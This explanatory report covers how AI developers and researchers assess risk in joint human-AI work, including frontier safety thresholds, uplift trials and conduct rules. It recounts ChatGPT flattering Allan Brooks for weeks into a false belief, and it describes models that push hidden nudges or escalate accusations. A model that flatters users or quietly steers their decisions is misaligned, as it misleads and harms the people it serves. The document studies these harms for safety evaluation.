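# Safety frameworks for human-AI co-creation: how jointly produced outputs are assessed for risk

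## What is a joint human-AI output, and what makes it hard to assess?

Co-creation is work in which a person and an AI model both shape the result, usually over several exchanges. For example, a programmer might keep half of a model's code and rewrite the rest, or a manager might debate a plan with a chatbot until little of the first draft remains. The joint output is what the two produce together, such as text, code, an image, a plan or a finding. The joint outcome is what happens in the world because of that work, including any change in what the person believes or does. Most of the models involved are large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and write replies to what the user types.

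The flaws in an output do not always predict the harm it causes. A flawed plan may never be used and so hurt nobody, while a conversation of polite, mostly accurate sentences may leave someone believing something false. Safety testing has concentrated on outputs, mainly the model's share of them, because they are much easier to collect and score than outcomes.

An outcome is emergent when it arises from the interaction and nobody could have predicted it from the person or the model alone. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for abilities that appear as models grow, which is a separate idea.) *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes emergent harm, which needs no attacker, from the harm that follows when someone deliberately breaks a model's safeguards. The worry is that a model working as its makers intended can still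 do damage in an ordinary conversation.

### What research on co-creation has studied

Research on co-creation developed within the field of human-computer interaction and has focused mainly on creativity and ownership. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers from the field's leading venues over twenty years. They count as co-creation any activity in which AI helps people complete creative works and both sides contribute, but exclude routine automation, such as spell checking, and purely analytical work that generates nothing new. Their seven open challenges start with creativity and ownership, then trust and transparency. Harms appear later in the list, under social impact (job losses, harmful content) and under ethics and bias (for instance, over-reliance on the AI).

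*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) uses an even narrower definition, in which the person and the system must adapt to each other and share an artistic goal. It excludes academic writing and software development. The remaining 62 papers cover systems such as Cobbie, a robot that sketches on paper with a person and draws only when handed the pen. Their recurring questions are how much control users have and whether they trust the system, enjoy the work and feel that the result is theirs.

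Some of this emphasis comes from how the reviewers searched, since a review limited to artistic projects will find few accounts of serious harm. But people in the field had noticed the gap earlier. *Identifying Ethical Issues in AI Partners in Human-AI Co-Creation* (2022) describes the ethics of co-creation as "rarely explored in the literature", and *An Ontology of Co-Creative AI Systems* (2023) treats the shortage of research on the human side as the field's most serious ethical concern. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that collaboration researchers have studied medical decisions and writing at length but largely overlooked malicious uses. They doubt that the lessons from this research apply to malicious use, because people who intend harm hide their methods and assessing them requires attention to the worst case, whereas studies of writing assistance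 look at the average user.

### Three cases

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied people with almost no laboratory experience attempting advanced biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, including handling tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells and cloning DNA. They had a list of goals and a fully equipped room but no protocol or teacher, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Some could use only the ordinary internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The joint output of a novice and a model is a set of instructions and a list of materials, while the joint outcome is whether the cells in the dish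 live.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts the conversation that followed. Brooks wondered whether ordinary mathematics was too flat for the world it describes, the replies praised his insight, and within days he and the chatbot had a theory of numbers that change over time. He came to believe, wrongly, that the theory had broken modern encryption, and he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Brooks had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but each time the reply assured him that the discovery was real. The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report,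 though Milton counts 19 days. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview divided the work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and gave mostly project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The model read the literature, did the mathematics and found an attack that two years of expert review had missed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. HAWK was not yet in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack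 in June and gave advance copies of the work to the US government and industry partners.

### Why such cases are hard to assess

Whether a joint output is dangerous depends a good deal on who has it. Instructions for growing cells are coursework for a biology student and already familiar to a virologist, but they may be the missing step for someone who wants to build a weapon. An attack on a signature scheme helps people choosing a standard, and it would also help a forger if anyone relied on the scheme. Circumstances matter as well as intentions and skill, even for ordinary advice. Moving spare cash into shares suits a person with a steady income but can leave another without next month's rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "user welfare safety" for how safe a model's advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances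 and vulnerabilities.

Most tests are not designed around a particular user. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that evaluators write standard prompts in advance and so assume one "universal" user. They add that models adjust to who the user appears to be, so two people may get different answers to the same question. When users explain their situation, they leave things out, often because they do not know which facts matter, and a person with bad intentions will lie.

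Time makes trouble of another sort. One compliment on a question about pi is harmless. Three weeks of them, sent to a man who keeps asking whether he has lost his mind, are something else. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a test of single replies can miss this. Harmful behaviour may be compositional, meaning that each reply looks benign and the damage lies in the repetition. Or it may surface only after several turns, so that a test of the opening reply never meets it. (They reserve the word "emergent" for this late appearance, a narrower use than the one above.)

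Reading only the end of a conversation can also miss the problem. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a model that helped a user weigh a decision, pushed one option at a single point, and then went back to helping the user weigh it, so the last reply gave no sign of the push. A fact-checker wouldn't catch everything either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that a chatbot trained to win approval can support a false belief with carefully selected truths.

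Even with a full transcript of what both sides wrote, an evaluator can find manipulative language but needs evidence about the person to tell whether it changed their decision. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and describe the delusions in them as "often co-created or encouraged by the chatbot". If that is right, a reader who saw only one side of such a log would miss how the belief grew.

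Joint outputs can also be hard to assess because they have many contributors. Law and company policy commonly distinguish three roles: the developer, a company that trains the model; the deployer, an organisation that offers it in a product; and the user, a person who works with it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in Brooks's case, whereas a bank that builds a help desk on another company's model is only a deployer. But these three roles do not cover everyone who contributed to what happened to Brooks. In Milton's account, Brooks supplied the ideas and the persistence, while ChatGPT supplied praise and made the ideas look mathematical. A recent OpenAI update let the chatbot draw on details from his earlier chats. Four old friends saw screenshots and were enthusiastic. Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, whose first reply was that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the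 theory were viable. When he later put the question to Gemini in neutral, hypothetical terms, the answer was that the odds of a real discovery approached zero, and his belief soon collapsed.

If any one of these had been missing, the three weeks might have gone differently. Testing ChatGPT alone can show how readily it flatters, but not how much the flattery mattered compared with the other factors. This combination of causes also makes it hard to assign blame, and in some cases nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

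### The tests in use

Much routine safety testing relies on a few methods, including benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so developers can compare models. In red teaming, people or other programs deliberately try to get a model to produce harmful output. Developers report the tests they ran on a new model in a document called a system card.

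Vaccaro and colleagues find the same gap in all of these evaluation methods. Benchmarks are static, so they cannot measure effects that build up over a long exchange. When people take part in a test, they usually judge the answers rather than use them. For example, Google asked experts to judge the accuracy of Gemini Ultra's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Red teaming tends to stop as soon as harmful content appears, so it doesn't show whether anyone could use that content, and it rarely compares the result with what the same person could do with a search engine. System cards then summarize the findings too briefly for outsiders to repeat the work.

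In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) are more favorable to one group of these tests, those that probe whether a model could help with something like a biological weapon. They consider these tests good practice because they are, in effect, tests of a human-AI team. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Such a test is meant to assess what a person could do with a model, but if it ends once the model has written a dangerous paragraph, it has assessed only the model.

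Answering the rest requires an experiment on people. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. They are usually randomised, which means they assign participants to groups by chance so that the groups should differ only in whether they have the model. The control group goes without it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, this group was 76 novices who had the internet but no AI models. A confidence interval is the range of values for the true effect that fits the data at a stated level of confidence, usually 95 per cent. It is wide when there are few participants or few successes.

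### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, October 2023) proposed a way of ordering all these tests, and a lot of later work builds on it. The paper starts from safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials used to examine each component for ways it could fail, then judge the whole system by the combined results. That approach fails where software and people interact freely, because some properties belong to the system as a whole and not to any of its parts.

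Their framework has three layers, each covering more context than the last. Capability evaluation examines the technical system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation examines who uses the system, what they want from it, how it affects them, and how well the person and the system perform together. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only once a great many people use the technology.

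Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them requires a study of people, because belief depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the product labels its text as machine-made. Neither a model test nor a laboratory study can settle whether public trust in the media suffers, because that depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions.

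Co-creation belongs mostly to the human interaction layer, but the HAWK result also raises a systemic question, because Anthropic expects that human researchers may become the bottleneck as models produce findings faster than anyone can check them. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the layers overlap. Red teaming, for example, is a capability test, but a tester who records how much effort it took to get harmful help also learns something about human interaction.

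Researchers outside Google DeepMind also use the framework. Kempermann and colleagues cite it when they argue that advice should be tested against particular users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about disagreement among the people who label training data, sets out the same layers.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, argue that model developers are best placed to test capability. They assign tests of human interaction to the companies that build applications, together with designated public authorities, and tests of systemic impact to wider public bodies. Of the safety evaluations they could find in 2023, 85.6 per cent tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. Researchers have since run more tests with human participants, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large one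 can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models are released almost weekly.

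## How do AI developers' safety rules treat joint work?

AI developers publish two kinds of rules that bear on joint work. A frontier safety framework sets out which model abilities require which safeguards, and it concerns catastrophic risks. A conduct document describes how a model should behave in any conversation, including when someone wants help with a letter.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The current frameworks of the three leading American developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models and reached version 3.1 in April; and OpenAI's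 *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise its framework, but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026.

### The person each threshold assumes

All three frameworks use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that require a developer to apply stronger safeguards. Most misuse thresholds describe an assumed person, the kind of help that person gets, and how this compares with what they could do without it.

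| Threshold | Assumed person | Help that counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Expertise that would otherwise mean recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
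| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process with laboratory equipment | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
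| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Nobody, or someone who only sets the goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
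| Google, cybersecurity | Not specified | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds show most clearly that the assessment covers a person and a model together. The threshold for non-novel weapons pairs the model with someone who has, for example, an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. Such a person lacks ordinary competence in the field, so a model might cross this threshold just by explaining known methods patiently and correctly. The threshold for novel weapons pairs the model with a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic assumes this team can already do much of the work, so the threshold depends on whether the model could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need. The novel weapons are also more harmful, with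 effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

A model could therefore cross the first threshold but not the second, because patient explanation adds little for a team of PhDs. A model could also conceivably cross only the second, if it were very good at one narrow design problem but no use to a beginner who can't keep cells alive. A single score for the model would not be enough to assess both thresholds, because the result depends on what the human partner lacks.

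The human partner that the rules assume has also changed over time. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold about helping "moderately resourced state programs", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, it revised the novel-weapons threshold again to better match the threat it had in mind. The current wording assumes a team that an attacker could realistically have.

Google describes the human partner by their resources, whereas OpenAI, and Anthropic in its lower threshold, describe the partner by their training. These criteria would classify a wealthy amateur and a virologist with little money differently, and it isn't obvious which of them gains more from a model.

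### What counts as a difference

A model's measured risk depends as much on what it is compared with as on who is using it. Suppose each year's model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous year's. No release would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but after five releases the total gain over the tools of 2021 would be ten points. A fixed baseline counts the earlier gains, which is presumably why all three companies use one somewhere in their safety rules.

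When deciding whether to release a model, Google can also compare its capabilities with those of other publicly available models. If a competitor's model has reached the same level with weaker protections, Google reasons that releasing its own is less likely to raise the risk materially. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to release a model, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

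The marginal view has merit, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is readily available. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and total risk can rise while each company's contribution looks small. Anthropic gives a version of this worry as its reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. It had previously implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it now presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. They object, however, that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

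### From the definition to the test

A developer whose threshold describes a person and a model does not necessarily test both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, comes close to describing co-creation. One of its examples of dangerous biological help is information that resembles direct contact with an expert and is good enough for successful troubleshooting. Troubleshooting is joint work because the novice reports what went wrong, the model suggests a cause, and the novice tries again.

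The routine tests before release are narrower. OpenAI runs evaluations that it can repeat quickly for each new model, and describes them as measuring proxies for the real risk. A low score can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore adds other evidence, such as red teaming by experts and slower tests by outside organisations. It also treats a single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

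Google similarly tries to avoid underestimating its models. Its testers give a model extra computing time and "scaffolding", which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. They also set an alert level intended to warn them before a model reaches the threshold. These measures are sensible, but they reveal much less about whether a nervous beginner would follow the model's advice properly than about what the model can do.

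Companies do consider who the user is when they choose safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan conversations for dangerous material and block it, and exempts some trusted users from them. A vetted biologist may therefore get an answer that an unvetted user would not. Google lists user verification among its possible measures. Both practices are only as effective as the vetting.

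In cybersecurity, models are coming to need less help from the person that safety frameworks assume is involved. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that nobody has to direct each step. At that level, the person's skill no longer limits the damage much, though somebody may still choose the target. Uplift is a less useful measure here, because a beginner and an expert who type the same goal could get much the same attack.

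Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. Its policy used to list cyber operations as an ability under active assessment, but never as a formal category. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite removed that reference without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect cyber risks to end in catastrophe.

Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems, meaning ones that might act against their developers' wishes. It does not assume a malicious user, but it still depends on how people use the system, because it covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at one company but not at another that gives it less access. Google's nearest equivalent is based on the model's own abilities, in particular whether it can understand its situation and get around basic oversight.

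### When the partner is a whole company

The frameworks treat joint work most directly in the area of AI research. The developers worry that models will speed up the development of better models until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Whether this is happening depends on how a company works with its models, so the thresholds describe the company as well as the software.

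A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is reached if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of completing the step from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks.

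Google has separate thresholds for AI that accelerates AI development and AI that automates it. The acceleration threshold is met when AI has sped up development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. To meet the automation threshold, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google expects acceleration to come from models built into the way people work, "rather than the model alone". Someone who steals the model doesn't get the workflow, so Google recommends somewhat lighter security for acceleration than for full automation.

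Anthropic's threshold is the most elaborate. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if progress accelerates dramatically, for which there are several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in the overall abilities of AI.
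- The rate is double both what the company would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would seem likely.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. A developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms (how much it gets from each unit of computing) each year, which gives a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. Two years of such gains multiply, so doubling the rate gives a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year.

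The arithmetic also shows why this test is demanding. If computing power still only triples, because nobody can build data centres any faster, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81, which is a factor of 27. The researchers and their models must then fit three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) into one. A company could double the output of every researcher and still fall well short. Anthropic itself says that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and it reworded the policy in April 2026 because readers had confused the two.

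The July version also clarifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one. This choice is defensible if the concern is runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been hard to turn into a workable test. But it leaves out how much people and models achieve together compared with people alone, which is the most interesting quantity for anyone who wants to know how much of the work is joint.

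By November 2026 the threshold had become a practical matter. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Days later, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

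These two findings support each other, but METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns abilities overall. Progress may well be faster on tasks with clear answers, so METR's result could overstate the overall acceleration. It could also understate it. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR compared the new pace with one that AI had partly raised, and the gap from unaided progress would be larger. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

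Crossing the threshold still has consequences, though it no longer implies a pause. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects and keep comprehensive logs of the work that goes into building its models. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must also submit the report to at least one outside reviewer. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

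### Rules for the conversation itself

The frameworks guide a company's decisions about releasing a model, but they give the model little guidance when a user asks for something that is neither a weapon nor obviously harmless. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec cover those requests.

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 and uses it to train its general-access Claude models. It consists mostly of reasons for acting in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Two of its distinctions concern how the model and the user share responsibility. Claude should hold acts nobody requested to a higher standard than acts it was instructed to do, and it should treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm it facilitates but that occurs through another person's free choice. Similarly, people blame a financial adviser more for moving a client's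 money into a bad investment unprompted than for doing so on the client's orders.

Instructions do not excuse everything Claude does, so it must also consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether the user wants general information or step-by-step directions, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. This last consideration applies the frameworks' comparison to a single reply.

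OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means the model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. People's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value.

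Under versions of the Model Spec from 2025, the model was generally expected to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that the user supplied, even if the content was sensitive, but not to add further sensitive material of its own. OpenAI argued that transforming a text usually adds little risk, since the user already has it. A creative setting such as fiction could also justify violent or disturbing material that would be out of place elsewhere, but not the small class of content that OpenAI prohibited altogether. Both rules predate the October reorganisation, so they are a better guide to how OpenAI reasons than to its present wording. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that somebody is using a story as cover to obtain dangerous information.

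In an ordinary case, a tenant has written a post accusing her landlord, by name, of keeping deposits he owed to her and two neighbours. She asks a model to make it shorter and clearer.

Anthropic's constitution favours helping with the edit, because the tenant asked for it and any harm to the landlord would come through her own decision to publish. The landlord's interests still matter because he is a third party with no say in the conversation, so Claude might reasonably suggest that she keep to what she can document. OpenAI's 2025 rule supports the edit more directly, since the tenant supplied the text and wants it transformed. Under the October values, faithfulness supports making the edit, while honesty and harm minimisation support pointing out a claim that looks doubtful.

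The answer changes if the model, while editing the post, adds that the landlord has cheated dozens of people. The tenant never made that claim and nobody asked for it, so adding it would be an unprompted act under the constitution and new material under OpenAI's older rule. Calling the post a short story would do little to protect the landlord if it kept his real name and his neighbours recognised him and believed it.

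A harder case involves no new facts. The tenant wrote that the landlord "hasn't returned" the deposits, and the model shortens this to say he "stole" them. Each change looks like routine editing, but the finished post accuses him of a crime and may be more persuasive than anything the tenant would have written alone. The accusation is hard to classify as either instructed or unprompted, because she asked for a clearer text but not a stronger accusation. The best a model can do is detect the change in meaning and flag it to her.

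### Slow harm and harm without an attacker

The case of Allan Brooks, the recruiter who became convinced over three weeks with ChatGPT that he had broken modern encryption, would not have met any of these thresholds. He meant no harm and had no dangerous project. The closest match is Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns a model able to change beliefs and behaviour substantially "over the course of interactions". It is the only misuse threshold in the three frameworks that describes a conversation developing over time. But Google classes it as misuse, where the concern is someone exploiting the model's ability to persuade, and requires harm on a severe scale. Google also calls the threshold exploratory.

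The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and defined the Critical level as content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The 2025 version dropped the category. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead handles persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds the argument for this change unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

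The reason for leaving out such harms is clearest in the tests OpenAI applies before tracking a risk. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must not be able to cause it in the same way. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. One man's delusion is not severe enough. Even if thousands of people suffered similar harm, the last test would probably exclude it, because the damage builds over weeks and the company could change the model in the meantime.

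The developers openly defend this narrow scope. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get the attention they warrant. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. This makes sense, because a framework that covered every harm a chatbot might do would be long and vague, and staff who test for pandemic risks would have to spend their time on lesser harms such as bad financial advice.

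The argument is weaker where it relies on other rules to cover the remaining cases. The constitution addresses the behaviour in Brooks's case by instructing Claude not to flatter people or encourage a dependence that isn't in their interest. But this guidance on conduct sets no threshold at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring its products after release, and gives influence operations as its example. Monitoring suits influence operations because they leave traces such as coordinated accounts. But a man who talks to a chatbot about mathematics for three weeks breaks no rule and coordinates with nobody, so a monitor built to find attackers would be unlikely to flag him.

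## How is the harm a person can do with a model measured?

Many capability thresholds depend on how much uplift a model gives a particular kind of person, and uplift trials are the most direct way to estimate this. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. They say companies' tests can't be compared because the tasks, scoring rules and reports differ too much, and they propose a common design.

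### Three conditions and two ratios

The study has at least three conditions. In one, people do the task without AI but with search engines, documentation and their other usual tools. In another, different people do the same task with the model, through an interface like one they would use outside the study. In a third, the model does the task by itself.

The model-alone condition helps show whether the person contributed anything. A novice who hands in a good plan may have questioned and corrected the model or just copied its answer.

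Vaccaro and colleagues then define two ratios:

- **Uplift ratio:** U = (person and model together) ÷ (person alone)
- **Synergy ratio:** S = (person and model together) ÷ (person alone or model alone, whichever is higher)

Suppose 20 per cent of people complete a task alone, the model completes it in 60 per cent of its attempts, and 50 per cent of people complete it with the model's help. Then U = 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, so the model makes people two and a half times as likely to succeed. But S = 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83, so the pair does worse than the model would alone.

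A low S means people are getting in the model's way, so it can understate the risk of misuse. Anyone in this example who learned to let the model work alone would succeed 60 per cent of the time, three times the unaided rate. A high S is a reasonable goal when designing a medical team, but an assessment of weapons risk should use whichever score is higher, the pair's or the model's.

If nobody succeeds without the model, calculating the uplift ratio, U, means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled people to do something they could not do before, and think it deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

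The principle is sensible, but a small control group can have no successes by luck. If each of ten people has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A single success in the group with the model would then raise the flag even if the model had not helped. If nobody succeeds in either group, U is undefined and the trial provides little evidence about uplift.

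### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

No ethics board would let researchers ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar abilities. It is hard to know whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on the real one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task by features such as the expertise and time it needs, the fields of knowledge it involves and how easily others could detect it. Researchers could then calculate how similar two tasks are. They would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other, and use that relationship to choose proxy tasks.

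Their worked example compares making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The similarity between the tasks is 0.78, which their formula converts into an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid. These numbers are only illustrative and would make a poor standard, because the same settings would give two tasks with a similarity of zero a 68 per cent chance of being a valid proxy. The threshold for validity is also low. It requires a correlation of only 0.25, at which uplift on one task accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the other.

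More fundamentally, researchers can check the method only on tasks they are allowed to run. They will never be allowed to run the most dangerous tasks, so applying the method to those means extrapolating from safer ones. This would still be better than choosing a proxy by intuition.

### How sure a trial needs to be

Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance that a trial will report an effect that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance that it will miss one that does. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, when testing for dangerous abilities, researchers should accept a higher chance of a false alarm than of a miss. A miss may lead a company to give millions of people a model that helps some of them commit an atrocity. If the trial raises a false alarm, the company spends money on safeguards it did not need, and some honest biologists lose access to useful answers until a better trial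 corrects the mistake.

They therefore ask for trials with 95 per cent "power", meaning a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size. This is a fairly modest demand, because it only makes missing a real effect as likely as finding one that isn't there.

They also object when researchers treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A tiny trial will nearly always find no significant difference, whatever the model can do. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large.

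### A trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Their main measure was whether a novice completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 novices who could use models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

U is therefore 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79, which suggests that the models made novices perform slightly worse. But only nine people finished across the two groups. If two more people in the model group had finished, U would have been 1.18.

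The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24, which would mean a model cuts a novice's chances by three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean it raises them from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a doubling of the number of novices able to make a virus, which would worry most people.

The conclusion depends on how large an effect counts as dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect of concern, and the interval rules that out for these people, models and tasks. By the standard formula, a trial with this success rate needs about 50 people in each group to have 95 per cent power to detect a fivefold gain. It needs more than 500 to detect a doubling, about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A fivefold threshold makes trials affordable, but a model that tripled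 the number of capable attackers would fall below it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. Far fewer participants succeeded than they, or the experts and forecasters they surveyed, had expected. This left the trial underpowered, with about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results from the trial favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and those in the model group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

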